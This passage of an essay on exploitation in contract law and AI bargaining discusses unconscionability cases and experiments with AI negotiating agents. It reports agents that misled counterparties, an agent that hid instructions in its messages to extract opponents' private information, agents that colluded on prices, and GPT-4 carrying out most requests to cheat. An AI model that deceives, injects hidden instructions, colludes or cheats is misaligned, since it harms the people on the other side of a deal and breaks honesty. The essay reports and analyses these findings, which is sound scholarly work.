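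In Cresswell v Potter, reported in 1978, Mr Justice Megarry updated the terms "poor" and "ignorant" to mean "member of the lower income group" and "less highly educated". After her divorce, a telephonist had given up her interest in a property in return for release from the mortgage debt. Her former husband had a solicitor, but she had no one advising her. Two years later he sold the property at a profit of £1,400. Megarry accepted that a good telephonist needs skill, but thought she could still be ignorant about property deals. She won half of the profit.

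This rule is closest to Valdman's account, because it requires both a vulnerable seller and an excessive gain. But it defines vulnerability by the kind of person the seller is, whereas Valdman defines it by her situation. If the car seller is a well-paid engineer who is short of cash for one month, the rule does not cover her, because she is neither poor nor ignorant, even though she needs the money by Friday just as badly.

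Independent advice also helps sellers who don't know a fair price more than sellers who need the money. A lawyer could have told her that $4,500 was $3,100 too little, but she would still have had to sell. An AI assistant could now tell her the same thing in seconds, so sellers who have one may find it harder to plead ignorance.

### The stranded whaling ship

Judges have been more willing to help people who bargain for rescue at sea. In August 1849 the whaling ship Richmond ran onto rocks near the Bering Strait with an almost full cargo of oil. Winter was two or three weeks away, and the nearest safe port, in Hawaii, was 5,000 miles away. Three other whaling ships arrived, and one captain agreed to take some of the oil only if there was an auction. One captain bid a dollar a barrel, the other two bid 75 cents, and the Richmond itself sold for $5.

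In *Post v. Jones* (1856), the buyers argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that the sale was better for everyone than losing the whole cargo. This is the reasoning behind the non-worseness claim. The Court answered that this argument "proves too much", since it would justify any sale to a rescuer. There had been no market, no money and no competition, and the Richmond's captain had to take what the buyers offered. The Court held the sale invalid and treated the buyers as salvors, people who save property at sea and may claim a reward. They received half the value of what they saved, and were also paid for carrying the owners' half from Hawaii to New York.

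Suppose, using invented figures, that one ship took 700 barrels that sold for $12 each in New York, or $8,400 in all. Under the auction, its owners would have owed $700 and kept $7,700. As salvors, they would get $4,200 plus freight.

The Court based the reward on the danger, skill, labour and time involved, and on the whales the rescuers might have caught if they had stayed. It gave them nothing extra for the captain's desperation. This closely resembles Aquinas's rule for selling to needy buyers.

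The car buyer could reply that the Court called rescue at sea a public duty, and he has no duty to buy cars. Salvors can also count on a court to set a generous reward afterwards, which gives them a reason to help without bargaining first that the car buyer lacks.

### Undue influence

Undue influence is a separate doctrine from unconscionable dealing. In a passage that the High Court of Australia quotes in Kakavas v Crown (2013), Justice Deane explains that undue influence concerns the quality of the weaker party's consent, while unconscionable dealing concerns the stronger party's conduct.

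The leading English case is Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (2001), in which the House of Lords decided a group of appeals, mostly about wives who had put up their homes as security for their husbands' business debts. A wife can prove actual undue influence by showing that her husband bullied or threatened her into signing. She can also rely on presumed influence by showing that she trusted him to manage her financial affairs and that the deal calls for an explanation. A court will then infer that he abused her trust unless there is evidence that he didn't. The law assumes such trust in some relationships, such as that of solicitor and client, but not in marriage.

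Independent advice can help show that a wife acted freely, but it isn't conclusive, since she can understand a deal perfectly and still sign it because her husband expects her to. Advice can also protect a bank when a wife guarantees her husband's debts. The bank can usually protect itself by getting a solicitor to confirm that he has explained the risks to her.

The doctrine of undue influence is close to O'Neill and Korsgaard's reading of Kant, since both depend on consent. A claimant who proves actual undue influence need not show that the terms were bad, whereas most theories of exploitation require an unfair gain. But presumed undue influence depends partly on the terms, since giving one's solicitor a house needs an explanation, while giving them an ordinary birthday present does not.

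The car seller can't claim either form of undue influence, since the buyer's agent didn't threaten her and she had no reason to trust it. Suppose instead that her own AI assistant had managed her bills for two years, then advised her to sell the car for $4,500 to a company owned by the assistant's developer. She trusted it with her finances, and the price calls for an explanation. It isn't clear that a court would treat trust in software like trust in a solicitor, but the reasons for protecting her seem much the same.

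### Does the stronger party have to know?

In Kakavas, a man lost $20.5 million playing baccarat at a Melbourne casino between June 2005 and August 2006. He was a pathological gambler and claimed that the casino had exploited this. Earlier in the case, he had also argued that it lured him in with rebates on his losses and flights on its jet. The High Court found that he could make rational decisions about gambling, since he had negotiated terms with the casino and sometimes stayed away for months. It also found that his supposed disability was not evident to the casino's staff.

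The Court held that exploitation of this kind requires "a predatory state of mind". Indifference to the other side's interests isn't enough, and neither is constructive notice, where a reasonable person would have made enquiries and discovered the problem. But wilful ignorance counts as knowledge. In an earlier case, Amadio, the High Court set aside a couple's guarantee of their son's business debts because the bank's officer "simply closed his eyes" to their vulnerability.

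This is stricter than Ferguson's account, which also covers careless ignorance. The required knowledge differs too, because the Australian court asks whether the stronger party knew of the weakness, not whether he knew that his gain wronged her.

In Canada, a contract can be unconscionable even if the stronger party didn't know of the other's vulnerability, as the Supreme Court held in *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2020). David Heller delivered food in Toronto for $400 to $600 a week. To use Uber's app, he had to click "I agree" twice on a contract of about 14 pages, which sent disputes to mediation and then arbitration in Amsterdam. Starting that process cost US$14,500, all or most of what he earned in a year, and the contract didn't mention the fee.

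In Uber v. Heller, the majority of the Supreme Court of Canada found an arbitration clause unconscionable because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was improvident, meaning that it unduly benefited the stronger party or unduly disadvantaged the weaker one. Uber argued that unconscionability also requires the stronger party to take advantage knowingly. The majority replied that "inadvertent exploitation" disadvantages the weaker party as much as deliberate exploitation does. A knowledge requirement would also protect companies whose standard contracts reach people they never deal with individually.

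The Canadian view fits Steiner's claim that exploitation doesn't require intent. Unlike Steiner, the court didn't ask whether an earlier injustice had put Heller in a weak position. Its test isn't purely distributive either, because an unequal division of the gains isn't enough without unequal power.

German law is closer to Australia's on this point. Section 138(2) of the Civil Code makes a deal void if one party exploits the other's predicament, inexperience, lack of judgement or considerable weakness of will to obtain benefits clearly out of proportion to what they give in return. German courts generally require the exploiting party to know about the weakness and the disproportion, and to make use of them. The section covers weaknesses other than need, as Wood's account does, but Wood doesn't require a disproportionate price.

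The split matters a great deal for software. Suppose a buyer's bargaining agent learns to make low offers to sellers who reply quickly, and nobody knows that these sellers are in trouble. A Canadian court could still help them, but an Australian court probably couldn't unless the buyer had deliberately avoided finding out. If the agent works out that a seller is desperate, the outcome may depend on whether the agent's knowledge counts as the buyer's. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* explains that a party raised this argument in *Quoine v B2C2*.

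### The car sale in court

The table gives a rough idea of how the seller would fare under each test if she complained about the $4,500.

| Test | Her position | The price | Would she win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | She understood the deal but had few alternatives | Well below market | Doubtful |
| England, poor and ignorant sellers | Depends on her income and experience | Probably a considerable undervalue | Only if she is poor, inexperienced and unadvised |
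| Undue influence | No threats and no relationship of trust | Calls for an explanation | No |
| Australia | Her need must impair her judgement, and the buyer must know | Evidence of exploitation | Probably not |
| Canada | Financial desperation can count | Well below market | Quite possibly |
| Germany | Her deadline may be a predicament | About 59% of market value | Uncertain |

Australian judges have listed "poverty or need of any kind" among the disadvantages that can support a claim of unconscionability. But in Kakavas the High Court required a disadvantage that seriously affects a person's ability to judge their own interests. A seller who has correctly worked out that $4,500 is her best offer is judging her interests well.

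The seller's case is strongest in Canada. The majority in Uber v Heller said that almost any deal will improve a desperate person's situation, so courts should ask whether the stronger party has been unduly enriched. One sign of this is a price far from the usual market price, a test close to Wertheimer's fair market value standard. Under this approach, the buyer can't defend the deal by saying that the seller gained $500.

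German courts often look for a price about half or double what something is worth, as a guide rather than a fixed limit. Half of $7,600 is $3,800, and she would not have sold the car for less than $4,000, so no price she would have accepted was low enough to meet that guideline.

The woman who had no deadline and sold for $5,500 because the agent was a better negotiator has a harder case. She understood the contract, she wasn't desperate, and her judgement was as good as most people's. But the Canadian majority said that there are no rigid limits on what can make bargaining power unequal, and that differences in knowledge or experience may matter, so a Canadian court might count an extreme difference in skill. If it counted every difference, though, it would have to review ordinary haggling between a shrewd person and a naive one.

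### Paternalism and unpredictability

Judge Danaher, dissenting in Williams, thought the buyer seemed to know exactly where she stood, and asked whether courts should supervise how people spend their relief money. He noted that a washing machine might look like a luxury but bring in an income. He also warned that many poor people need credit, and that some shops take large risks to provide it and set their prices accordingly.

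In a 2000 article, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin answered the charge that the unconscionability doctrine is paternalistic. On her account, we act paternalistically when we substitute our judgement for someone else's on matters that are properly hers because we think ours is better. A court can instead refuse to enforce a contract because it doesn't want to help one person exploit another. Similarly, I can refuse to lend a landlord my van for a cruel eviction without having any opinion about whether the tenant was wise to sign the lease. *Uber Technologies Inc. v. Heller* (2021), a Harvard Law Review comment on the Canadian case, quotes a phrase that captures this idea: "too hard a bargain for a court of conscience to assist".

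This is a strong reply in Williams, where the store wanted a court order to take the furniture, but it doesn't answer all of Danaher's worries. If shops respond by refusing credit to poor customers, those customers lose out whatever the judge's motives were. Shiffrin's argument also needs an independent account of when a contract is exploitative, since it wouldn't justify a court in refusing to help enforce fair ones.

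Shiffrin's argument works less well for the car seller, because the buyer already has the car and isn't asking a court for anything. If a judge refuses to help either of them, the buyer keeps the car at the price he paid. A defender of Shiffrin could say that the buyer's ownership depends on the law's recognition of the sale, which a court may withhold. That might justify cancelling the sale, but letting him keep the car and ordering him to pay her more would go beyond refusing to assist him. Such an order would need a further argument, perhaps that he shouldn't keep what he gained by exploiting her.

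The other common complaint is that nobody can predict what courts will find unconscionable. Wright asked whether terms were extreme by the "mores and business practices of the time and place", which leaves plenty of room for disagreement. In Uber, Justice Brown agreed that the clause was invalid, but only because it denied Heller access to justice. He thought the majority's version of unconscionability would make contracts generally less certain. *The Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense* (2025) makes a related criticism of California courts that struck down arbitration clauses as unconscionable. It argues that the courts were really objecting on public policy grounds, and that their decisions threaten the consumer interests they were meant to serve.

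The Canadian majority accepted that fairness can't be reduced to a formula, but insisted that freedom of contract is still the general rule. A vague standard may also have an advantage when the stronger party is a capable agent. If the law struck down any price below half the market value, a buyer's agent could offer 51% to every seller desperate enough to take it. Under a vaguer standard, the buyer would have to offer more to be safe. But an honest dealer might also do this, or stop buying from people in a hurry.

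### Deals made by AI agents

Lawyers are only beginning to work out how these doctrines apply when an AI agent makes the deal. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) warns that rules about disclosure and consent become much harder to apply when the buyer or seller is an autonomous system. Wright, for example, asked whether each party had a reasonable opportunity to understand the terms. If Heller had used an agent that read all 14 pages and looked up the arbitration fees, Uber could argue that he had that opportunity even if he never saw what the agent found. That would weaken a complaint about unfair surprise, but he would still have had to accept the contract as written or reject it.

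Snell (2026) asks whether the "meeting of the minds" that a contract needs can take place when AI does the negotiating. He also tested whether ChatGPT favours some types of client over others when it helps them negotiate. Such a bias would matter for unconscionability, because a car seller who relied on a biased assistant might get worse terms than another seller with the same car, without either of them knowing.

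Consumer Finance Monitor also expects class actions over errors that AI agents repeat in thousands or millions of deals. Exploitation may be harder to litigate as a class action, because each seller who accepted a low offer would have had their own reasons. But if the agent records its reasoning, the sellers' lawyers could find out whether it lowered its offers when it detected that a seller faced a deadline. People who haggle in person rarely leave such good evidence of what they noticed.

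## Experiments with AI bargainers and the sum of small advantages

When AI agents bargain, researchers can compare hundreds of deals to estimate how much a better bargainer gains, an advantage that is hard to see in a single sale. Most experiments so far have had AI agents bargain with each other, so the results are only indirect evidence about what happens when a person haggles with an AI agent.

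### A week of trading by agents

The experiment closest to ordinary trade is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. In short interviews, Claude asked them what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their AI agents should bargain. The agents then advertised the goods to one another on the company's messaging system and haggled without consulting anyone.

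Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and the same goods. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

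Because many items sold in more than one market, Anthropic could estimate how the choice of model affected the price of the same item. On average, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. One buyer paid $65 for a broken bike when Opus was selling it and $38 for the same bike when Haiku was. Anthropic notes that the agents chose which deals to make, so the estimates may be too high if Opus was also better at finding good opportunities.

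The people with the weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the averages were 4.05 for Opus's deals and 4.06 for Haiku's. These averages are weak evidence of fairness, because deals that cheat buyers and deals that cheat sellers would cancel out. But people were also about equally satisfied with both models. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked what they had bought and sold in each, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. They were able to compare the results side by side, whereas someone who sells a bike in an ordinary market sees only the price she got.

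Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this was because their initial asking prices were higher. Anthropic acknowledges that this is hard to reconcile with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's instructions affect how well their agents perform.

The $2.45 is the difference between what the two models pay, and it doesn't show how far either price is from a fair one. Suppose a fair price for a lamp is $20, and an Opus buyer would pay $18.80 and a Haiku buyer $21.25. Opus would then underpay the seller by $1.20, and Haiku would overpay by $1.25. The gap would be the same if Opus paid $20 and Haiku paid $22.45, but then only the person represented by Haiku would have a complaint.

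Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) is a more controlled sequel, in which employees from six offices traded books. The French technology site Clubic reports that 201 employees took part. Each had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read, then sent an agent to find them a book. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to try to make sure everyone went home with a book. Anthropic re-ran the trading dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. Instructions to be ruthless raised a score of how well a book suited its new owner by 0.02 points, while using Opus instead of Haiku raised it by 0.12.

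That score depended on Claude's ranking of the books, which is a rough guide to what people wanted. When Anthropic compared agents' rankings with their owners', the two agreed on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Still, the considerate agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as the ruthless ones, so the instruction changed their behavior, with little apparent loss to the people they represented.

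### Knowing what the other side would accept

The buyer's agent in the car sale knows that the seller would take $4,000. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested how much an AI bargainer gains from such knowledge. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself over groceries such as a bag of rice. The most the buyer would pay was always higher than the least the seller would accept, and they had six rounds to agree on a price. In some trials both agents knew both limits, in others neither knew the other's, and in others only one knew the other's.

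Game theory predicts that an agent who knows both sides' price limits can take most of the surplus from one who doesn't. With all five models, the uninformed side got most of it instead. Suppose the surplus on a bag of rice is $1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about 70 cents as the buyer when only the seller knew both limits, and 68 cents as the seller when only the buyer knew them. Miceli-Barone and colleagues explain that the uninformed side asked for a lot and the informed side gave way.

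The car seller may still be at risk if the agent learns her limit. An agent that knows how little she would accept and still gives way is bargaining badly, and its developer can train it to do better. The researchers also trained agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, in this case profitable deals. The agents became stronger bargainers and less honest. Training both sides together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured sellers and reduced the total gains.

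Even without this training, the informed agents were seldom candid. GPT-5.2, which was also one of the five bargaining models, scored their honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for being helpful against their own interest. When only one side knew both limits, the informed agent's average score was between 1.0 and 1.3 for every model. A score of 1 means misleading but technically true, which fits the agent in the earlier example that used gloomy facts to talk a woman down to $5,500. (Whether people become less honest when they delegate to a machine is a separate question.)

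*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar test among its 15 scenarios. One agent knows the other's constraints, and the researchers look at whether it uses them to set offers that take as much of the surplus as possible. In their experiments on agents with competing interests, instructions to behave fairly were often not enough, and agents could still settle into exploitative strategies if doing so benefited them and nothing in the environment prevented it. So a car buyer who tells his agent to be fair may also need to limit what it can offer.

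The largest of these experiments was a competition at MIT. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, reports that Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between agents, over things like leases and employment contracts. One of the most successful agents hid instructions in its messages that got its opponents to reveal private information. This trick wouldn't work on a human tenant, who has no reason to obey instructions hidden in a message. Vaccaro says that different tactics work against AI agents than against people.

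### People facing an AI

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, compared AI agents with 216 people, with the two playing in separate groups. Groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, both can gain by trading it. In a version with three colours, groups of people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain, and groups of language-model agents achieved 62%.

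People and language models reached their results in different ways. People proposed trades that looked fair but were often rejected, while the language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave more away and usually had their offers accepted. A purpose-built program that estimated what others would accept did better than both. It made greedy offers, and many failed, but like the car buyer who offers everyone $4,500, it needed only a few people to say yes. Both language models date from 2024, so their generosity is a poor guide to how current agents bargain.

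Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, studied how people treat a bargainer they believe to be an AI. In groups of three, 2,234 people repeatedly divided 12 points, and any two members of a group could agree on a split. Labels on the screen identified each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled human faced one opponent with each label, their first offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The gap in earnings was about the same when players were told that the AI was acting for a person.

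People may therefore bargain harder against the car buyer's agent than against the buyer himself if they know it is an AI. That would help a seller who can wait, but not one who must sell by Friday. If she used an AI assistant, she might get worse offers because of it. But there was no AI in the game, so the experiment can't show how people would fare against a more skilful bargainer.

The evidence about persuasion is stronger. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

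Asking for a donation isn't bargaining, since there is no price to settle, but getting people to give money they had meant to keep is close to what the buyer's agent did to the woman who was in no hurry. She would have refused anything below $7,400 until the agent changed her mind. The result makes her case more realistic, but we learn less from it about the woman with the rent deadline, who gave in because nobody else could pay in time.

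In a direct test, experimenters would give people goods to sell, pay them according to how far the sale price exceeded a set minimum, and randomly assign each seller a human or an AI buyer. If some sellers also had a deadline, the experimenters could find out whether the AI gained more from skill or from the sellers' need.

### Glover's bandits and Parfit's torturers

In Project Deal, the stronger model's advantage of $2.45 a deal was small enough for people to overlook. But if the gap stayed the same and always favoured the same side, a million deals would move $2.45 million to that side.

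The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed losses like these in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. In the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's lunch. In the second, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. Every bandit still leaves with a hundred beans and the villagers are just as hungry, but no villager could notice the difference any one bandit made.

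If losses too small to notice didn't count, no bandit would do any harm in the second raid, which is absurd. Glover solves this by dividing the harm among the bandits. Each bandit causes a hundredth of each villager's hunger, and a hundredth of a lunch taken from each of a hundred people adds up to one lunch, the same as in the first raid.

Parfit's version, in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, replaces the beans with pain. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims, each wired to a machine. One turn of a machine's switch makes no difference the victim can feel, but a thousand turns cause severe pain. At first, each torturer turns one victim's switch a thousand times. Later, each presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse.

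This is harder than Glover's case, because we can count a missing bean, but it isn't clear that a pain is worse if the person in pain can't feel the difference. Parfit argues that the torturers act wrongly either way, because even an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong if it is one of a set of acts that together cause great harm, at least when the person doing it knows about the other acts.

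Losing money in bargaining is more like losing beans than like feeling pain. A buyer who pays $2.45 too much has that much less money whether or not she notices, though she can't see what she would have paid with a better agent. So we can say that she lost something without settling whether unfelt pain is bad.

But each of Glover's villagers loses a hundred beans, while a million deals might take $2.45 from each of a million people. What the losses mean for anyone depends on how many of them fall on the same person:

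| People on the losing side | Deals each | Loss per person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | $2.45 | $2.45 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | $245 | $2.45 million |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | $2,450 | $2.45 million |

If people had the better agent in half their deals and the worse one in the other half, their gains and losses would roughly cancel out. This is less likely if, as Vaccaro fears, the best agents go first to people who can pay for them, because the same people would then lose each time.

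The villagers also get nothing for their beans, whereas people who bargain usually gain something. Suppose a hundred traders come to the village instead, and each buys one bean from every bowl. A villager would sell a bean for anything above 10 cents, a fair price is 12 cents, and the traders pay 11. He ends up with $11 for his lunch, which is $1 more than it was worth to him and $1 less than a fair price. No number of these deals would leave him worse off than making none. Glover's and Parfit's cases show that tiny losses can add up to a large one, but not whether getting less than a fair price counts as a harm.

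### When one system makes all the deals

Each bandit in the second raid can say that the villagers would have been almost as hungry if he had stayed at home. If a thousand dealers each gain $2.45 from the same woman, each can say something similar. A single company whose agent makes all thousand deals can't say this, because it took the whole $2,450. It is like a bandit who comes back to the same bowl a hundred times, taking one bean each time. We don't need Parfit's point about sets of acts by different people to explain why the company is responsible for the total.

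People's luck also varies less when every bargaining agent runs on the same model. Human hagglers have different habits, so a naive seller might meet a tough buyer on Monday and a generous one on Tuesday. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how copies of the same model tend to make the same choices. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a computer game gave their code branch the same name. If buyers' agents all run on a model that treats a quick reply as a sign of desperation, a seller who replies quickly will get a low offer from all of them and can't protect herself by shopping around.

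Agents can also stop competing with one another. Anthropic put three to eight of them in a market where they all sold goods with the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no way to talk to each other, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

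This makes fair market value less reliable as a practical test. If every buyer's agent pays $2.45 less, the going rate falls by $2.45, and anyone who looks up recent sales will conclude that the price is normal. Wertheimer doesn't have to accept that conclusion, because his benchmark is the price in a hypothetical competitive market, but recent sales were the best evidence of that price and he can no longer rely on them.

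Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to trade at a scale and speed beyond direct human oversight, and they warn that this could increase inequality. No person could check a million deals one by one, but a company that finds a problem in its agent can correct all the agent's future deals with one change, which is much easier than persuading a hundred people to change their behavior.

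### Who could complain about $2.45?

Suppose the stronger side's extra $2.45 is unfair. If one company takes it from the same woman a thousand times, she has a serious complaint, even though no single deal would give her one. Similarly, an employer who cuts five minutes' pay from each of a worker's 240 shifts a year has taken 20 hours' pay from her, and the small size of each cut doesn't excuse that.

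If a million people lose $2.45 each, their total loss is about 790 times the $3,100 that the car seller lost, but none of them has to bear the total. If losing $3,100 meant that she couldn't replace her car and lost her job, many people would rather protect her than save a million others $2.45 each. So taking a trivial amount from each of a million people doesn't seem to add up to a serious wrong to anyone.

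They could still amount to a serious wrong of another kind. A grocer whose scales read 1% too heavy costs each customer a few cents, but we would think much worse of him than of a clerk who once kept a few cents of someone's change. The grocer makes a lot of money from a deliberate policy, and he relies on nobody spending an hour to recover a few cents. Nearly all his customers share this weakness, so his policy resembles exploitation even though none of them is in need.

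However, the grocer is lying about the weight, whereas an agent can bargain slightly better than its opponents without lying. Suppose a supermarket works out that it can charge two cents more for a tin of soup without losing customers. It might make millions from this without wronging anyone. If each sale is fair, the total gain is fair too, and a large profit doesn't show that the sales were unfair.

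But a company that makes so many deals can know more about them than the people on the other side. Ferguson's bus passenger isn't to blame for an unfair fare, partly because he can't tell whether he or the bus company gains from it. The participants in Project Deal couldn't see the $2.45 either, and Anthropic found it only by analysing 782 deals. A company with records of a million deals could do the same analysis and check whether its agent gets its best prices from people who are in a hurry or have weak agents. If the company finds this pattern and changes nothing, it no longer has the passenger's excuse that he couldn't know who was gaining.

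## Who exploits when an AI agent bargains for someone else

Most theories of exploitation require the exploiter to gain, and Ferguson's also requires him to believe that his gain wrongs the other side, or to be at fault for not realising it. These theories are hard to apply when the party who gains is not the one who knows about the other side's weakness. In the car sale, the buyer gains $3,300 and may know nothing about the rent, while the agent has worked out the deadline and gains nothing. A company may also learn from its records that its agent gets the best prices from people in a hurry, but its customers get most of the benefit.

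The same thing can happen without AI. Suppose a dealer hires a negotiator to buy cars and pays him the same salary whatever the cars cost. While the dealer is on holiday, the negotiator hears about the woman's rent and beats her down to $4,500. The dealer never hears about the rent. If the dealer had done this himself, he would clearly be an exploiter, and it would be odd if hiring someone made the exploitation disappear.

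We could avoid this result by dropping the requirement that the exploiter gain. Ehring, in *Must Exploiters Objectively Benefit from Exploitation?*, disputes that wrongful exploitation has to benefit the exploiter objectively. Wood's example of a patriot who blackmails an official and expects to die for it supports the same conclusion. The negotiator would then be an exploiter because the low price serves an aim he has taken on. But this leaves open whether the dealer, who has the car, is an exploiter too.

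### Proxies and beneficiaries

*Exploitation and Joint Action*, by Malmqvist and Szigeti, examines cases where one person exploits another and a third person benefits, starting with two kinds that Wertheimer discussed. In the first, someone asks a proxy to get him a benefit, and the proxy just follows orders or doesn't know the deal is exploitative. The person who gave the orders is the exploiter. In the second, a Legal Aid lawyer advises her client to reject a generous settlement because she wants a test case that would help many other people. The lawyer is the exploiter, because winning the test case is her own aim.

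The car buyer's agent seems to be a proxy, but one who has information the buyer lacks. Wertheimer's proxy is ignorant and works for someone who may know exactly what is going on.

Malmqvist and Szigeti add a case of their own, in three versions. An elderly man hires a poor migrant woman to do his housework for very little, and gives the money he saves to his son. In the first version, the son doesn't know where the money came from, so he is innocent. In the second, he has been demanding money and has told his father to cut his costs, no matter how. He is complicit, because he knows, or could and should know, what the cheapest housework is likely to involve. But they don't think he is an exploiter, since his father decides what the woman earns. In the third, the son suggests hiring her, interprets for his father and eats the meals she cooks, and they treat him as exploiting her jointly with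 his father.

A buyer who tells his agent to pay as little as possible, no matter how, seems like the son who demanded money, except that the father has interests of his own and could have refused. If the agent has no interests and is only a means, the buyer can't say that he only encouraged someone else to exploit the seller. He therefore looks more like an exploiter than the son does, at least if the buyer could foresee how the agent would bargain. A buyer who asked for "a good price" and expected to pay $7,000 is closer to the innocent son, although that son didn't ask for anything.

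### The user, the firm, the developer and the agent

Suppose the buyer uses a bargaining service that charges 10% of what it saves him off the market price. The firm that runs the service builds its agent on another company's language model. At a price of $4,500, he saves $3,100, so the firm gets $310 and he keeps $2,790.

| | Gain from the low price | Information | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $2,790 | Perhaps none about the seller | Gives instructions and can set a minimum price |
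| Firm | $310 | Records of every deal | Sets the agent's standing rules |
| Developer | Perhaps a few cents in usage fees | Tests of how the model bargains | Trains the model |
| Agent | None | The seller's messages | Makes the offers |

The user gains most, but he may have less control than it seems, because users' instructions had little effect on prices in Project Deal. He could still forbid the agent to pay less than $7,000, which would limit its offers rather than ask it to be nice.

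Because the firm takes a percentage, it has a stake in every cheap purchase. If it finds that its largest fees come from sellers in trouble, believes that this wrongs them, and continues anyway, it meets both of Ferguson's conditions, even if none of its users do. A flat fee of $10 per deal would weaken the case against the firm, though it would still profit if low prices attracted customers.

The developer is less directly involved in the sale. If it sells a general-purpose model, it seems wrong to say it exploited the woman just because it earned three cents from her messages. The developer may still be to blame for how the model bargains. If it rewarded the model for getting low prices, and saw in testing that the model made worse offers to people who mentioned debts, it would have little excuse for releasing the model as a haggling tool.

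If exploitation only has to serve the exploiter's aims, the agent itself might be an exploiter, since it pursues a low price. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as "negotiating" and "colluding" but explains that these words refer to patterns of behaviour and don't imply intent or moral agency. That choice of words doesn't settle whether an agent could ever be responsible. But calling the agent an exploiter wouldn't help the seller much, because the agent has no money to repay her.

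### What people ask for when they delegate

Delegating can also change how people behave. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three laboratory experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Someone who can choose among agents can presumably settle on one who shares little, without asking anyone to be selfish. Like the car sale, the experiments involved dividing money, but the recipients, unlike the seller, couldn't turn down an offer.

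Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested delegation to machines. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways: by writing a rule for each roll, by choosing example data to train it on, or by setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let people choose whether to delegate, with very similar results:

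| Method | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training examples | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

The last figure may exaggerate the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a person who avoided both extremes counted as a partial cheat. But the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that between a third and a half of those who set a goal dishonestly cheated as much as possible, which is hard to explain by the dial's design.

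In later experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a language model. They asked both for about the same amount of cheating in the die-roll task, and asked the model for slightly more in a task about declaring income for tax. But GPT-4 carried out 93% of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, while human agents carried out 42%, even though the humans earned a bonus for following instructions. In the tax task, the figures were 61% for GPT-4 and 26% for humans. The models in the study are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often.

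These experiments suggest that people use vague instructions to get results they wouldn't openly ask for. That is relevant to the car buyer's excuse that he only asked for a good price, even though the experiments are about lying and his agent told no lies. They also show that by replacing a human negotiator, the buyer may lose someone who might have refused to use the woman's rent against her. The most effective safeguard Köbis and colleagues tried was an explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions. The buyer could similarly tell his agent not to offer a seller less for being in a hurry.

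### Hard bargaining as a job

A lawyer who presses the other side hard in a negotiation may say that this is her job, and up to a point we accept that. Her client needs someone on his side, especially if the other party has a lawyer too. The result may be fairer if each side has a determined advocate than if both advocates try to be fair to everyone. On this view, the role permits conduct that would look callous in a private person. A defender of the car buyer's agent could likewise say that its job is to get him a good price and that someone else is responsible for looking after the seller.

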